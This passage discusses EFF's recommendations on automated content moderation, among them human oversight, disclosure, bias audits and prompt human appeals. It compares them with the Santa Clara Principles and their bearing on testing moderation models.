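Four of EFF's eight recommendations bear directly on testing. Automated tools should help moderators without replacing them. Companies should disclose when they use automation and regularly audit it for bias, especially in small languages and conflict zones. Human moderators should decide appeals promptly. EFF also wants companies to audit their outside vendors and assess how their moderation affects human rights, and it urges lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation or dictate how platforms design it.

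EFF's first recommendation is stricter than the Santa Clara Principles, which EFF quotes and builds on. The Principles allow automatic removals and suspensions, with or without human review, when a company has "sufficiently high confidence" in their quality and accuracy. A model that passed every test described here could meet that standard and still be unacceptable under EFF's recommendation. EFF's case for caution is strongest for content that has to be judged in context, and weaker for copies of known scams. The audits EFF proposes would reveal uneven treatment of languages and groups if auditors could draw their own samples. Neither EFF nor the Principles specify how accurate a model must be, so each organisation still has to set and justify its own threshold.
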